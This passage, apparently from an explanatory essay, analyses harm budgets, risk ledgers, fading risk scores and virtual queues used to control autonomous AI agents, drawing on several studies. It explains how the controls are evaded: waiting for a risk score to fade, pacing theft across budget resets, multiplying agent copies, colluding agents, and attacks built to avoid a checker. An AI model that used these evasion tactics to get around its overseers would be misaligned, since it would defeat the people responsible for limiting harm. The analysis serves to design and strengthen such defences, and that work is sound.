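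With a budget of 5 percent and a charge of 1 percent per action, the system can approve five actions. The sub-agents' failures may be correlated in any way, because adding up their probabilities does not require independence.

The "given the full history" condition is the difficult one. Suppose half of all proposed software patches have no risk and half have a 2 percent risk, and a monitor rates every patch at 1 percent, which is correct on average. If the parent agent tends to pick the risky half, perhaps because bolder patches look more useful, five approvals can carry a combined risk of nearly 10 percent under a budget of 5 percent. The charge has to account for why the agent chose each patch, and Wang's theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate such a charge.

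Wang also models how authority spreads when nothing limits the total. What matters is how many sub-agents with real authority each authorized agent creates on average. If each one creates three candidates and promotes a fifth of them, this number is 0.6. In the model, every authorized agent has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe:

| Authorized sub-agents per agent | Chance of any catastrophe |
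|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.7% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% |

In the last row, making each agent 500 times safer lowers the chance of a catastrophe only to 51.1 percent. This is because the family of agents has about that chance of growing forever, and with unlimited attempts, even a tiny risk eventually leads to a catastrophe. Real systems stop growing at some point, so the figure illustrates a danger in the structure and is not a forecast. A fixed budget prevents endless growth because it eventually blocks all promotions.

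In Wang's simulation of 200,000 jobs, a parent agent created several candidates and activated the one that looked best. The agent could create only five candidates when all of them counted against its budget. Counting only the activated one let it create 14, and usefulness rose by 5.75 percent. This result follows largely from the setup, since a budget of 5 percent covers only five candidates at 1 percent each.

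The scheme depends on the sandbox being isolated. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents all began in test environments with accidental internet access, so a ledger that exempted work inside the sandbox would have recorded nothing.

When an agent delegates work, the ledger also needs a rule that stops it from giving each sub-agent a full copy of its budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires that the sub-agents' budgets total no more than the agent's own, and returns anything unused to a shared pool. These budgets limit computing resources, not harm. In 50 trials with three agents each, the delegated budgets never exceeded the total. However, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it, because the number of tokens a language model call uses is known only after the call ends. A harm ledger has the same problem with any action whose charge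 can't be bounded in advance.

### Risk scores in long loops

Some agents work through tasks for days without a person watching. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, point out that most safeguards reset with every task. If a safeguard stops 95 percent of attacks and its failures are independent, an attacker who tries once per task has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tasks.

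Carrying over a fading risk score gives limited protection because an attacker can wait for the score to fall. Suppose the system blocks risky tasks while the score is at least 0.5, an attack raises the score to 0.8, and the score loses 30 percent per round. It falls to 0.56 after one quiet round and 0.39 after two, so the attacker can try again after two rounds. This wait is the same however long the loop runs. A virtual queue has a similar weakness, because quiet tasks drain it whether the agent is behaving well or an attacker is waiting.

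Wu and colleagues built LoopHarness, which stops the score from fading once the agent has clearly broken a rule, for example by resubmitting rejected work or altering its stored memory. Risky but authorized work and a checker's uncertainty don't stop the fading. If they did, ordinary work would gradually shut the agent down.

They tested three versions of the score on 200 tasks for each waiting time:

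| Risk score | Attacks that succeeded after 1 quiet round | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets every round | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Fades by 30 percent | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Never fades | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LoopHarness also keeps a separate count of irreversible actions that its rules flag as unauthorized or linked to an attack, and halts the loop when the count reaches a budget *B*. If at most *m* irreversible actions can happen between checks, up to *m* − 1 more may get through before the halt. Other unauthorized actions look permitted under the rules, and a checking model has to catch them. If it detects each round that contains one with a probability of at least *d*, the expected total of unauthorized actions is at most

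*B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/*d*

With *B* at 3, *m* at 2 and *d* at one half, this is eight actions, whether the loop runs for ten rounds or 10,000. The *B* + *m* − 1 part holds even if the checking model helps the attacker. It comes from the counter, which never goes down, and doesn't depend on the permanent risk score. The score stops a patient attacker from getting new chances.

The weak point is *d*. Wu and colleagues tried 18 variations of an attack designed to avoid detection, and the system stopped at least 51 percent of attempts under each, or 39 percent when the checker was the same model as the agent. They note that these rates don't measure *d* directly. In their main test, LoopHarness let through 0.1 percent of attacks, compared with 88 to 98 percent for simpler systems. But they aimed each kind of attack at one component of LoopHarness that the simpler systems mostly lacked, so a large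 gap was to be expected.

### Whether good conduct should refill the budget

A ledger that never refills will eventually stop any agent that carries some risk. At 0.02 points per task and 500 tasks a day, the office agent would use up a 500-point budget in 50 days. After that, it could only refer tasks to people, even if it had never made a mistake. An office that wants the agent to work for years has to add to the budget.

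The simplest way to restore a spent budget is to refill it at a steady rate. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent's temporary extra permissions draw on a budget that refills like a token bucket, up to a maximum. When the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its extra permissions until the budget recovers. This works well for permissions because the system can take them back. A refilling budget for harm would set the same limit on every time window as a queue with a cap, so it would not limit total harm over the system's lifetime.

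An agent that has done a thousand tasks well is probably safer than an untested one, and it seems wasteful to treat them alike. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) lowers an agent's trust level after a failure and raises it again only after sustained good performance, when the estimated probability of responsible behavior passes a threshold such as 0.98. If the estimate starts at one half and every operation counts equally, 49 clean operations are enough to pass that threshold, or 98 if there has been one failure. Either way, the record is too short to provide much evidence about an event that happens once in a million tasks.

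The main objection is that later good conduct does nothing for the person already harmed. Suppose an agent leaks one client's file, which adds 50 points to the queue, and then handles 2,500 tasks safely. With an allowance of 0.02 points per task, the queue removes all 50 points, but the file is still public. The 2,500 later clients received only the service they were owed, which does not compensate the first client.

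Refilling the budget can also make agents and their developers careless. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) compares automatic refunds to seat belts that lead people to drive faster. If the system quietly undoes a failed action, returns the budget and tries again, there is almost no penalty for a mistake, and the developer benefits from the speed while others bear the consequences of the failures. The paper argues that a reversed action should still leave a permanent record that affects how far others trust the agent later.

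"Refilling" a ledger can mean returning a reservation, lowering the charge for future actions, or erasing a past charge. Returning a reservation is fine when the harm didn't happen. For example, if the ledger holds $520 for an order and the supplier refunds all but $100, it can release $420, as long as the record still shows the failed order. Good conduct can justify a lower charge for future actions because it is evidence about their risk, but it can't justify erasing a charge for harm that has already happened.

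If the office wants the agent to keep working after the budget is used up, someone should have to approve a new one. Mohammadi leaves the old limit unchanged and records the extra exposure in a separate, audited account. The record then shows that a person chose to accept more risk, and it still includes the earlier losses.

### Who sets the budget and when it resets

The agent shouldn't set its own budget, and the team that benefits from its speed is a poor choice too. If the harm is leaked client files, the clients have the strongest claim to help decide how many leaks are acceptable.

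Whoever decides also has to convert a tolerable loss into a budget of charges, which is a different number. If the purchasing fleet's owner doubled the budget because average losses were only about half the limit, overspending would become much more likely.

Resetting a ledger weakens its limit, as it does with a queue, because a fleet can use one day's budget just before midnight and the next day's just after. Counting each charge for 24 hours would prevent this, but it would not stop an attacker who spreads a theft over many days. When Mohammadi simulated an attack paced over three budget periods, resetting the ledger each period let 72 percent of the attack through.

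People who approve exceptions need a limit as well, or a busy manager may approve everything. Allowing at most 50 exceptions per period restored 93 percent of the work that came after the burst and added $75,000 in exposure.

### Shared accounts and attacks on the budget

If every copy of an agent has its own account, the office can multiply its harm budget by starting more copies. A hundred copies with 500 points each could cause 50,000 points of harm. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* therefore ties the budget to the owner's credentials, so that sub-agents draw on the same account as their parents. Mohammadi's ledger checks three accounts for every action: the agent's, its workflow's and the owner's.

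Servers that share an account have to agree on its balance. If two servers each keep their own copy and reconcile them later, both can approve charges against the same last $50,000. To prevent this, servers have to coordinate before they approve a charge, which takes time and may block work when the connection between them fails.

Sharing also lets one agent use up everyone's budget. *Big Bird* (2025) describes this attack on web browsers that limit how much websites can learn about a user through measurements. An attacker registers many domain names and uses them to exhaust the shared privacy budget on each device, which leaves honest websites with empty and biased reports. Because domain names cost very little, the paper aims to make the damage depend instead on how many real users and user actions an attacker can attract.

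An attacker in the office might send the agent hundreds of fake invoices until the ledger refuses all payments. No money would be stolen, but suppliers would go unpaid. Separate limits reduce the damage. In the purchasing simulation, a rogue workflow cut the number of orders an innocent workflow could place to 48 percent of normal. Limiting the rogue workflow to 60 percent of the budget raised this to 89 percent. Capping each agent at 5 percent also reduced the amount 40 colluding agents could move, from $459,000 to $200,000.

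Another defense is to deduct more from an agent's budget for repeated requests. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, each earlier request, including refused ones, increases the deduction for the next, and the increase halves after a set time. If each request adds 100 percent of the normal deduction and the halving time is an hour, an agent that has just made three requests faces four times the normal deduction on its next one, or two and a half times if it waits an hour. This slows an attack, but it also penalizes an honest agent that retries after a network failure.

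A permanent risk score is even easier to exploit, since the attacker needs to trigger it only once. When Wu and colleagues simulated an attack meant only to trigger the score, LoopHarness completed the full set of tasks in none of the runs. They conclude that such a system needs a secure way for an authorized person to clear the score for a particular purpose. The office should probably also keep a small reserve for corrections, because an agent that has sent a file to the wrong client may need to send another message to limit the damage.

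### A queue as a pacing signal

A ledger limits total expected harm but doesn't help the agent use that budget well. If an office agent has a budget of 20 points of expected harm for 1,000 tasks and acts directly whenever the ledger allows, it has to refer the last 600 tasks and achieves an average value of 4.

A virtual queue can spread the charges out, because it grows when they run ahead of an even pace, here 0.02 points per task. With *V* at 0.01, the agent soon settles into its usual mix of direct actions and checks. The ledger runs out after about 960 tasks, and the average value is about 7.5. Starting the queue at 0.75 brings the average close to 7.75, the best possible. With *V* at 1, the queue would never get high enough to change a decision, and the average would stay at 4.

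If the queue is badly tuned, the agent wastes some of its budget, but the ledger still enforces the total. A bad choice of *V* is therefore much less dangerous than when the queue is the only control.

Mohammadi proposes a related signal, risk pressure, which makes approval stricter as the remaining budget shrinks. A queue would also account for timing, since having spent 85 percent of the budget is normal near the end of the purchasing fleet's day but alarming in the first hour. The fleet can spend $250 per step at an even pace, and routine orders use about $200, so the queue would stay low for most of the day. During the burst, proposed charges reach nearly $20,000 per step, and the queue would rise almost at once. The remaining budget could then go to the most valuable orders instead of the earliest, though nobody seems to have tested this.

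Wang's analysis supports using a price in this way. In a simplified model with stable conditions, the best plan gives authority to another sub-agent only if the added value per unit of risk exceeds a fixed price. The price is generally higher when the budget is smaller. A queue could find that price during the job, as it does for the office agent.

The virtual queue and the ledger have to stay separate. After a quiet week the queue may be back at zero, which means only that the agent is no longer ahead of its planned pace. The ledger's balance should not have changed since the last irreversible action.
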